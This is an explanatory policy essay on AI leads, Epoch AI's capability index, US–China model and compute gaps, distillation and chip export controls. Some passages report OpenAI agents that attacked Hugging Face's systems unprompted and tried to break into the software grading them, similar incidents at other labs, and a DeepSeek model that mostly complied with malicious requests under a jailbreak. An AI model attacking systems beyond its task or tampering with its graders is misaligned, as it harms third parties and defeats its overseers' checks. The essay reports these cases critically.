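# Does a Lead in AI or Neurotechnology Give Control over Advanced Intelligence?

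## What counts as a lead, and what would it mean to control the course of AI?

A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, compete to build the most capable AI, and their governments now treat that competition as a matter of national power. Politicians and company heads often defend the effort and its speed by claiming that whoever is ahead will decide how people build highly capable AI, who may use it and under what rules.

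Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, gives one of the more careful versions in its policy paper *2028* (2026). It argues that the political systems in which the most advanced AI first appears will "shape the rules and norms" for its development and use, and that democracies should have this responsibility. President Donald Trump was blunter, writing "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in a post on 14 September 2026, as Scribner (2026) reported in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*. On the web page for its *AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House states that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and reap broad economic and security benefits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went furthest, saying on 8 September that if China were to pull away on AI, "then nothing else would matter", according to The Straits Times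 (2026) in *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*.

Trump and Bessent speak of a contest that somebody wins, while Anthropic expressly rejects the idea of a finish line and expects a continuing struggle for advantage, in which the reward is influence over rules. Anthropic's sentence is also about countries, so it does not imply that Anthropic, or any other company, would write those rules.

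The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, agree that there is no finish line but draw the opposite lesson. They argue that knowledge about AI leaks, so a leader that speeds up often speeds up its rivals too, and that an American lead is worth having only in the way that a lead in any other global industry is. Anthropic, by contrast, thinks that the United States and its allies could lock in an advantage of 12 to 24 months. This disagreement is partly about facts, but it also arises because "lead" and "control" each have several meanings.

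### The technical terms

A modern AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a developer adjusts by running large amounts of data through the model in a process called training. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Training a frontier model and using it to answer users' requests both require compute, the computing power of specialised chips in data centres. Anthropic regards compute as the most important ingredient because, for more than a decade, models have become more capable as developers used more of it.

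Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run these open-weight models and alter them, for instance by removing their safeguards. A developer can also copy a model's abilities without its weights through distillation, which means training its own model on the other model's outputs. As a sign of this, Arbel and Tokson mention that V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, repeatedly called itself ChatGPT, the product of the American company OpenAI.

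Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do a growing share of the work of building more capable successors. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that this was starting to happen across the industry and that AI had advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Both make a lead more important, because a developer whose models speed up its own research might get far ahead of everyone else. Arbel and Tokson doubt that such a lead would last long, but they grant that superintelligence could bring enormous strategic advantages.

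### Four kinds of lead

Anthropic divides the competition into four fronts: intelligence (who develops the most capable models), domestic adoption, global distribution, and resilience, by which it means political stability through the economic transition. It treats compute as an input to all four. For testing the claim about control, it is more useful to count compute as a separate lead, because the owner of the chips and the maker of the best model are often different parties. Resilience can be set aside here because it is a condition of a whole society. That leaves four kinds of lead: model capability, compute, domestic adoption, and global distribution.

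The United States has a much larger lead over China in chips than in models. Its lead in models is only a few months, according to estimates collected by Tuquero (2026) in *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI*, for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies owned.

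The United States trails many countries in AI adoption. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) ranks the United Arab Emirates first, with 70.1% of its working-age population using AI, and the United States 21st, with 31.3%. The American figure in late 2025 was low enough that Microsoft noted, in *Global AI Adoption 2025*, that leadership in innovation and infrastructure can achieve only so much by itself. These percentages measure how many people use AI, not what a country's factories, ministries or armed forces do with it, which may matter more for national power.

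Global distribution is about whose models and hardware the rest of the world uses. *America's AI Action Plan*, the White House strategy, makes this a separate aim and calls for the United States to drive adoption of American AI systems, computing hardware and standards throughout the world. A country that is second in capability could still lead in distribution. In one of Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, Chinese data centres with older chips and cheaper, second-tier models serve a large and growing part of the world economy, especially in poorer countries. Beijing gains influence over those markets even though American models are still somewhat better.

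*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), a newsletter essay by a commentator on AI and education, lists a dozen areas in which a country might lead, including robotics, energy, cyber defence and technical education. He argues that one country may lead in some of these areas and its rival in the others. For example, an American model might be the best at difficult mathematics while more factories, vehicles and hospitals run on Chinese systems.

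### Companies and countries

The same separation appears among companies. Epoch AI found that Google owned more AI compute than anyone else at the end of 2025. In a separate analysis, it estimated that OpenAI, whose products set off the boom in data centres, used perhaps 10% to 15% of the world's operational supply at that time, and that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half. Some developers also rely on compute that other companies own. OpenAI gets its compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. Because use and ownership differ so much, Epoch AI began a second set of estimates in September 2026, with *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, to cover who uses the chips as well as who owns them.

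Alberto, another newsletter commentator, thinks OpenAI and Anthropic dominate progress at the frontier (*The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). If he is right, the two companies that lead in capability both rent their computing power, and one of Anthropic's suppliers is a competitor that builds its own frontier models.

A country's lead is therefore the combined lead of competing firms, so an argument that America must lead does not show that any particular American company must. The lead does not automatically let the government use those firms' systems, and it does not give a company the powers of the state that governs it. Governments and companies can also have very different interests. Scribner reports repeated clashes between the Trump administration and Anthropic, during which the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

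### Months ahead, and how much more capable

The lead that matters for most of these arguments is the time a follower would need to reach the leader's present capability, usually given in months. The capability gap is the difference between what the two developers' systems can do on the same date. The gap can grow while the lead stays fixed, although the two are easily confused.

As an invented example, suppose we measure a system's capability by the longest job it can finish on its own, counted in hours of a skilled person's work. The leader starts at 8 hours and doubles its capability every six months. The follower reaches each level of capability six months after the leader. After a year, the leader finds a faster method and starts doubling its capability every three months.

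| Date | Leader | Follower | Capability gap | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours | 6 months |
| After 12 months | 32 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours | 6 months |
| After 18 months | 128 hours | 32 hours | 96 hours | 6 months |

The follower is still six months behind, but the leader's system now handles jobs four times as long as the follower's, up from twice as long at the start. In general, if capability doubles every *d* months and the follower repeats the leader's path *L* months later, the leader's capability is 2^(*L*/*d*) times the follower's. The same six-month lead therefore produces a larger capability gap when progress is faster.

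A lead in compute converts into time at yet another rate. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog essay, equates ten times as much compute with a lead of about one to two years, or half to one full generation of models (GPT-4 to GPT-5 is one generation). This is only a rule of thumb, but it shows why a country can be overwhelmingly ahead in chips and only modestly ahead in time. Tuquero's experts describe an even shorter lead in models, and Anthropic attributes the discrepancy to smuggled chips, data centres abroad and distillation.

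The definition of a lead is hard to apply because it depends on what the follower does next, which nobody can observe in advance. Observers can only count how long the follower took on earlier occasions. Arbel and Tokson recount that OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before it answers), in September 2024, and that DeepSeek released its own, R1, four months later. The gap between release dates is an imperfect measure of OpenAI's lead in that technique, because a company may use a model internally long before the public sees it.

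Which of the two measures matters depends on how the lead will be used. A developer that wants to slow down needs to know how many months it can delay before others pass it. For coercion or defence, the size of the gap matters, or more exactly which capabilities it includes. Bauschard asks for "a material capability difference that changes what one side can do to the other", such as a system that can attack weapons and infrastructure in ways the other side can neither detect nor repair. Anthropic gives a similar example. Its Mythos Preview model can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. If a Chinese company had built such a model before an American one, Beijing would have been able to use it first against American infrastructure. Even a lead of a few months would have been valuable in that case, provided it was in the relevant capability.

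### Five powers under one word

"Control" over the course of AI can mean at least five things that a leading company or country might be able to do.

1. Set its own pace. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission.
2. Decide on release. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners only.
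3. Shape what others do. OpenAI committed itself to admitting independent evaluators soon after Anthropic had done so.
4. Prevent others from catching up. The US government restricts the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China.
5. Direct the finished system. OpenAI failed to do this in July 2026, when a swarm of its AI agents attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to.

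A leader can have one of these without the rest. For example, Anthropic chose its first partners for Mythos, but according to Scribner, the Trump administration stalled the model's release. So a government that had not built the model held part of the power over who could use it. Trump has written more generally that his administration already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies".

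Influence over others has been just as partial. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that the industry slow its gains in capability so that safety work could keep up. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support, according to Alberto, and OpenAI matched the commitment on evaluators. Trump refused the slowdown, and Beijing dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook". The White House later moved closer to Amodei on two other points. Its Accord on Super Intelligence, Amodei wrote in November, advocated measures similar to embedded evaluators across the industry, and it took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

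It is not certain that the lead caused the change, since Alberto observes that a series of hacks by AI systems had already made it more likely. Amodei believes that a leading company can pull others toward higher standards "with more force", through the recruits and customers who prefer a careful developer. But he adds that the method also works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead, and that being ahead accelerates the whole field, which would include the rivals the company is trying to influence.

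The power to hold followers back belongs mostly to states, since no company can impose export controls, but even states hold it incompletely. On 8 September 2026 three US agencies, the FBI among them, stated that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and other Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens (the small units of text that models process) from American frontier models since at least late 2024. Restrictions on chips did not stop that. If Amodei's reasoning about China is right, this weakness also limits how much a leader can slow down. As Bauschard summarises it, companies in democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects, so a leader that cannot hold its followers back has less time for caution.

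People who talk about winning in AI tend to assume that the winner will be able to direct the system. Bauschard finds this assumption in Amodei's September essay, which warns that AI could escape human control but, in its passages on China, treats it as an obedient tool of whichever state owns it. The attack on Hugging Face is evidence against making that assumption lightly. OpenAI was one of the world's leading developers at the time, yet its agents pursued targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the software that graded them. Amodei reports that similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

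## How far ahead are the leaders, and for how long?

In the year to August 2026, American companies usually matched each other's new records on public tests within four months. Chinese companies usually took five to eight months to match them. Both figures come from Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which most public estimates of AI leads now use.

### How the index combines benchmarks

A benchmark, a fixed set of problems for scoring AI models, is useful for only a few years. Once the best models solve nearly all of its problems, it no longer distinguishes them. A benchmark hard enough for the models of 2026 would have given nearly every model of 2023 a score close to zero. The ECI avoids this problem by placing many benchmarks on one scale, 41 according to Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Epoch AI wrote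 with researchers from Google DeepMind. DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, also paid for the paper, although Epoch AI holds full rights over the index.

The statistics come from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different exams. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

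1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how fast the score rises with capability around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty (145.4), but ARC-AGI has the steeper slope. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. A model with a capability of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI.

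Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from one large collection of scores. A model from 2023 and a model from 2026 may share no benchmarks, but models released between them were tested on both the older and the newer ones, which lets Epoch AI place both models on the same scale. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. Every other model's score has a range with a 90% probability of containing the true value.

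### Points and months

To turn a gap in points into a lead in months, one needs the speed of the frontier. Epoch AI found that the highest score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. An earlier Epoch AI analysis put the rate at about 15. The conversion is then

lead in months = 12 × gap in points / points per year

so a four-month lead is worth 4.7 points at the lower rate and 5 at the higher one. Like any measured lead, this one looks back: it is the time since the leader was where the follower is now.

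When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon measured by the research organisation METR. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes to do it, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. By that conversion, a leader four months ahead has a system that can handle tasks about twice as long as the follower's system can.

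### Changes at the top

OpenAI's GPT-4 held the highest score for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top position changed 17 times from February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, to June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

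These numbers make the competition between companies look more even than it was. In the scores Epoch AI published in September 2026, eight of the 17 changes at the top were OpenAI replacing its own model. OpenAI held the top position continuously from December 2025 to June 2026 with four successive models. The seven-week median therefore partly reflects how often OpenAI releases models.

Anthropic ended that run on 9 June with Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (161.1) and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 5 (161.6) scored slightly lower. By November, Anthropic had Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI had GPT-6.2 Astra. Zvi, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, reported that the two were level on the ECI. A different composite index, from the company Artificial Analysis, put Fable 5.2 three points ahead of Astra, and Google's new Gemini 4 Neon only one point behind Astra.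 So Anthropic led or shared the lead, depending on the index.

### How long rivals took to match each record

We can measure a company's lead as the time from its record to the first model from another company with an equal or higher score. The time that a record stands can be shorter than the lead, because a company may beat its own record before another company catches up. The September scores give these results for the records set between August 2025 and April 2026.

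| Record | Score | Time until another American company matched it | Time until a Chinese company matched it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) | 150.0 | 3 months (Google) | 8 months (Z.ai) |
| GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI, October 2025) | 150.3 | 6 weeks (Google) | 6 months (Z.ai) |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google, November 2025) | 153.1 | 3 weeks (OpenAI) | 6 months (Alibaba) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI, December 2025) | 155.1 | 4 months (Anthropic) | 7 months (Moonshot AI) |
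| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI, February 2026) | 156.2 | 4 months (Anthropic) | 5 months (Moonshot AI) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI, March 2026) | 158.6 | 3 months (Anthropic) | Not matched by mid-August |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI, April 2026) | 161.7 | 7 weeks (Anthropic) | Not matched by mid-August |

Small differences in score can change individual entries. In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came within a tenth of a point of GPT-5.2 Pro, a gap far smaller than the margin of error. If that counted as a match, OpenAI's lead would have been eight weeks instead of four months. The overall pattern is more reliable, since Chinese companies took longer to match the leader than the nearest American rival did in every row.

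The results agree fairly well with Epoch AI's longer comparison of the two countries. Since 2023, every frontier model has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. Anthropic gave a vaguer estimate in May 2026, putting American systems "at least several months ahead" and calling such estimates necessarily uncertain.

Chinese models took seven months to pass OpenAI's full o1, longer than the four months between the preview version of o1 in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1. R1 scored 139.7, above the preview but below the full version, which OpenAI released that December and which scored 142.7. The first Chinese model to pass that score was Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking, in July 2025.

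A national lead may also depend on very few companies. In July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3, which scored 157.3. By mid-August the best scores from Google, xAI and Meta were 157.1, 156.2 and 155.2. These differences are too small to rank the four companies reliably, so at that point only OpenAI and Anthropic held the measured American lead over China. Google's position looked better by November, at least on the Artificial Analysis index.

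### Open-weight models

The lag of open-weight models indicates how soon the leaders' abilities become available in models that no developer controls. To estimate it, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found the most recent date on which the leading model at the time was not significantly better. The average time between the two dates was four months, slightly more than the three months Epoch AI had found for January 2023 to October 2025.

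The four-month estimate is generous to open-weight models. To allow for error, Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores, and it counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older record holder in at least 5% of these recalculations. When it required the open-weight model's actual score to be higher, the lag rose to six months. The average gap was 8 points, which is six to seven months of progress at 14 to 15 points a year. OpenAI took eight and a half months to make a similar gain, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Six months or more therefore seems a better estimate of how long an open-weight model takes to equal a closed one, while four months is the point at which the tests can no longer rule out that it has.

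The open-weight lag overlaps with China's, since the best open-weight models of early 2026 came from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. But in July 2024 an American company, Meta, published the weights of Llama 3.1-405B, which scored marginally higher than OpenAI's GPT-4o, released ten weeks earlier. According to Anthropic, Chinese developers seem to be starting to keep their best models to themselves, so open-weight models could fall further behind even if Chinese companies do not.

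Zvi judged that by November, about five months after Fable 5 came out, there was still no open-weight model in the class of Claude Fable. Artificial Analysis then showed a very large gap between open and closed models.

### Why the estimates disagree

Some of the disagreement is statistical noise. Epoch AI's 90% range for Kimi K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7. Even if the record holders' scores were exact, that range would put K3 anywhere from a little over four months to eight months behind the American frontier.

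Published scores also change, because Epoch AI refits the whole index whenever it adds models or results. Meta's Muse Spark had 155.1 points in the data behind the open-weight estimate and 152.6 in the September edition, a difference equal to about two months of progress at the frontier. Comparing scores from different editions can therefore create or erase an apparent lead.

The choice of benchmarks matters even more, because a general index averages over skills and a model can be further ahead in one than in another. Epoch AI calculates separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cyber tasks, and gives the example of a model that scores 160 in mathematics but only 155 overall. At the current rate of progress, that model would be about four months further along in mathematics than in general ability. A highly specialised system may get a low general score despite being very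 capable in its field. A government worried about cyberattacks should therefore not rely on the general lead, since the gap in finding software vulnerabilities could be larger or smaller.

Developers can also train their models specifically to do well on well-known benchmarks. Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, whose questions developers have not seen, and suspects that developers of open-weight models optimise harder for the public ones. If so, the true lag is longer than the index shows. Epoch AI runs some of the tests itself and collects results from independent leaderboards, which makes it harder for developers to select flattering results but does not prevent them from training for the tests.

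Some official evaluations measure safeguards rather than capability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that R1-0528, a DeepSeek model from May 2025, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American reference models. Anthropic cites this result as a reason for concern about Chinese models. The difference in safeguards is large, but it does not show how many months ahead American models are in capability.

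### What outsiders cannot see

Public indices rank only models that testers can use. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro took the top position on the ECI in April 2026. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a restricted release that month, and the model does not appear among the index's record holders. If Mythos Preview was the stronger model, Anthropic was already ahead during OpenAI's seven weeks at the top. The same problem arose in June with Claude Mythos 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, points out that outsiders could not evaluate the model independently because Anthropic did not release it publicly.

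Safeguards can make the scores of public models harder to interpret too. Fable 5 refuses some requests that its filters flag, and testers can choose to have an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer those instead. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5, this happened on roughly 8% of tasks. Testers must then choose whether to measure what Fable 5 can do or what a customer gets, and the two scores can differ.

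The companies have better information about themselves. According to *Epoch AI*, a third-party reference page about the institute, Anthropic keeps its own version of the ECI, which covers about 300 models and uses hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. An outsider who saw a model's high internal score could not tell how many months ahead of a public rival the model was.

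Secrecy can make the measured lead smaller or larger than the real one. Epoch AI expects it to hide part of the lead of closed models over open ones, because the leading closed developers sometimes hold back their most capable systems for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Between two closed developers, the error depends on how long each waits to release a finished model. Suppose the leader waits one month, the follower waits four, and their releases are five months apart. The leader then finished only two months earlier. With the waiting times reversed, it finished eight months earlier. Each company knows its own delay but has to guess its rival's, so even the leader does not know exactly how long it could wait before someone overtook it.

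## Why do followers catch up, and can a leading country prevent it?

A follower rarely has to repeat all of the leader's work. It can read about some of that work, hire people who did it, or extract the results from the leader's product. Chips are much harder to copy, so American policy has concentrated on them.

### Papers, people and proof that something works

When a leader publishes its research, followers can copy the method. In June 2017 researchers at Google published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. A transformer processes all the words of a passage at once, learning which ones matter for interpreting each of the others, so developers can spread its training over thousands of chips. OpenAI, then a small lab, released its first GPT model, which used this design, a year later. It eventually overtook Google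 in generative AI, which is why Arbel and Tokson use the transformer as an example of a leader's knowledge leaking.

OpenAI copied Google's transformer design within a year but took much longer to overtake Google. ChatGPT appeared more than five years after "Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the design. The paper did not show that transformers would keep improving as developers made them larger, and OpenAI had to raise the money to find out.

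Employees who change companies take with them knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed. All eight researchers who wrote the transformer paper later left Google, and one of them joined OpenAI. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a Cairo Review essay critical of American chip policy, recounts that former OpenAI executives founded Anthropic in 2021. By early 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had replaced GPT-4 at the top of the ECI. The founders also needed large investments and a great deal of compute, so one cannot infer from those three years how much time their experience saved. Arbel and Tokson say that knowledge can spread through the poaching of researchers, but they do not estimate the effect.

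Learning that something can be done can help a rival catch up, even if the rival doesn't learn how. Researchers had long speculated that a model would gain new abilities if it could compute for longer before answering. OpenAI said little about how it had built o1, but the release showed that the approach worked at scale, and competitors redirected their efforts towards it. DeepSeek released R1 four months later, but it may already have been working on reasoning models, so developing the method may have taken it longer than that. A company can prevent rivals from learning what is possible only by hiding what its model can do, which is hard to do while selling it.

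### Copying the product

On the day a leader releases a model, a follower can start distilling it by sending it a very large number of questions and recording the answers. According to Arbel and Tokson, Anthropic has documented more than 16 million exchanges by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, few enough that many of the accounts could have looked like ordinary busy customers.

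Blocking fraudulent accounts would not end the practice. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that foreign developers also buy records of conversations that other people had with the model through legitimate accounts. In October 2026 Anthropic stopped users from editing conversation history, which makes the model's reasoning harder to extract, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026). China rejects the American accusations.

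It is unclear how many months distillation has saved Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware treats distillation's role in the progress of DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as speculation. Distillation lets a follower copy only what the leader has already made available. American developers use Chinese models in a similar way. The South China Morning Post reported that Thinking Machines generated some of the early training data for its Inkling model with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and other models.

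A follower can also buy some of what it needs to catch up. Dagher (2026) writes in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* that American firms build training data and sell it to Chinese labs, whose models benefit from it.

Stealing a model's weights would be the fastest way for a follower to catch up. The thief would have the complete model and would need only enough chips to run it. But the thief could not learn from the weights alone how to train a better successor, so a spy might value the developer's code and research notes more. Arbel and Tokson consider AI companies easier targets than classified nuclear facilities, with security that is often too weak to stop skilled state hackers. As evidence, they mention at least one known breach in which intruders took proprietary data from a major AI company, but they do not cite a confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights.

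Open-weight release gives everyone a model's weights legally and at once. DeepSeek built smaller versions of R1 on Meta's Llama models. After R1 came out, Meta reportedly set up "war rooms" of engineers to work out DeepSeek's techniques, so knowledge flowed in both directions. Leaders can control this channel better than most others by keeping their best weights private, but they cannot stop a follower from publishing its own weights a few months later.

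Some technologies spread to rivals far more slowly. Arbel and Tokson point to stealth aircraft and to extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest circuits on chips. Countries have kept leads in both for decades because the knowledge is of little use without factories, enormous investment and manufacturing skills that nobody can learn from a paper. Frontier AI depends on chips made with EUV machines, so a country that cannot keep its AI research secret may still be able to limit how much a rival does with it.

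### How chip export controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, has restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022. Sellers need a licence, which BIS can refuse. The rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. This matters because the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures chips for Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips. BIS can also put a company on its Entity List, after which suppliers need a licence to send it controlled goods.

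BIS measures computing power in units of total processing performance (TPP). For a single chip,

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits per operation

Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800. Adding up the TPP of many chips gives a rough measure of a company's output or a data centre's computing power. This measure leaves out the speed of memory and of the connections between chips, which both matter a great deal in training.

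Anthropic cites an analysis of Nvidia's and Huawei's product plans, which found that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would produce only 4% as much total compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei's output could still grow over that period. If Nvidia's output tripled, for example, Huawei's could grow by half and still fall from 4% to 2% of Nvidia's.

So Huawei can be growing quickly and still falling behind. It shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, according to a former congressman in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). Those figures count chips, and a Huawei chip may do much less work than an Nvidia chip.

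The 4% forecast covers only two companies, so it does not measure the whole gap between the countries. Google and Amazon design their own chips, Huawei has Chinese competitors, and Chinese developers also use American chips. Another study that Anthropic cites estimates that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions.

China's main difficulty is manufacturing. It cannot buy EUV machines, so it has to rely on older deep ultraviolet equipment. It also cannot make high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, in large quantities.

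### Smuggled, rented and permitted chips

Chinese companies have evaded the controls by smuggling chips and by renting chips in other countries. In one case, federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. Anthropic also cites US government and media reports that DeepSeek trained a recent model on banned chips.

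The case of Megaspeed shows how hard it is to establish whether a company has smuggled chips. The Singapore-based company, which operates data centres in Malaysia, spent over $4.8 billion on Nvidia chips within two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). American officials suspected it of smuggling, and the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List on 23 November 2026. Megaspeed denies diverting chips. Singapore also investigated and found too little evidence that the company's former chief executive had committed a crime, according to Head Topics' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026).

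The export controls applied to shipments, so Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips could rent time on them in Southeast Asian data centres without smuggling anything. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models on restricted chips in the region.

BIS issued a rule against this in November 2026. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this limit to about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Dividing 12 million by 15,800 TPP per chip gives a similar figure, about 760. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies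 that meet reporting requirements.

The data-centre control covers chips already abroad. An operator needs authorisation to start using them to give Chinese customers more than the permitted amount of compute, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that already served such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that share workloads, but a Chinese company might still rent smaller amounts at many unconnected sites. This would be more useful for serving customers than for training a frontier model, because training needs large numbers of closely connected chips.

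The government has also allowed some sales. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip, which is one generation behind Blackwell, to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent. None of them had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 sales to China. If all the approved chips had been H200s and had gone to China, their combined compute would have been more than a thousand times the level at which a foreign data centre now needs a licence to serve Chinese companies.

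### Current bills on chips and distillation

Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the package. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access to advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way to track the location or inventory of exported advanced chips. The Match Act would have American officials first negotiate with allies over restrictions on chipmaking equipment, then impose controls on foreign firms such as ASML, the Dutch maker of EUV machines. Lawmakers softened the Match Act by letting toolmakers service restricted machines already in China with American permission.

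Several other bills address distillation. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would create a public list of foreign attackers and authorise sanctions against them, according to FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill. A House committee approved the bill unanimously in April 2026. The Senate's BLADE Act adds a confidential channel through which developers and the Commerce Department could share information about attacks, according to PolicyRisk's *BLADE Act*. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* describes a House bill from October that relies on voluntary standards for detecting and preventing distillation.

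The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) argues that existing laws on computer fraud and trade secrets are probably too weak to stop state-backed copying on an industrial scale. It also warns that a badly drafted law could discourage legitimate research, since developers and academics use distillation for ordinary purposes. Sanctions are also hard to apply because the government has to identify the developer behind thousands of false accounts, or behind a purchase of conversation records from a third party.

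### Could tighter policy secure a lead of 12 to 24 months?

Anthropic thinks that the United States and its allies might lock in such a lead if they blocked smuggling, foreign rentals and distillation. In its optimistic scenario, American companies release a major advance in 2028 and China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this policy because Chinese developers copy its models and sell cheaper alternatives. Nvidia has the opposite interest because the policy reduces its sales, and it lobbied against the remote-access rule, arguing that the rule would backfire on the United States.

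Astral Codex Ten's rule of thumb is that ten times as much compute is worth one to two years. An 11-fold advantage would then be worth about 12 to 25 months, which is close to Anthropic's estimate. But this assumes that followers learn no more from the leader than they did when the rule held. Chinese models have trailed by only seven months on average, despite the large difference in chips. Tighter controls could remove some of the help their developers have had, but would do little to stop them learning from published research, from engineers who change jobs, or from seeing that a new method works. The lower end of Anthropic's range is therefore more plausible than the upper end.

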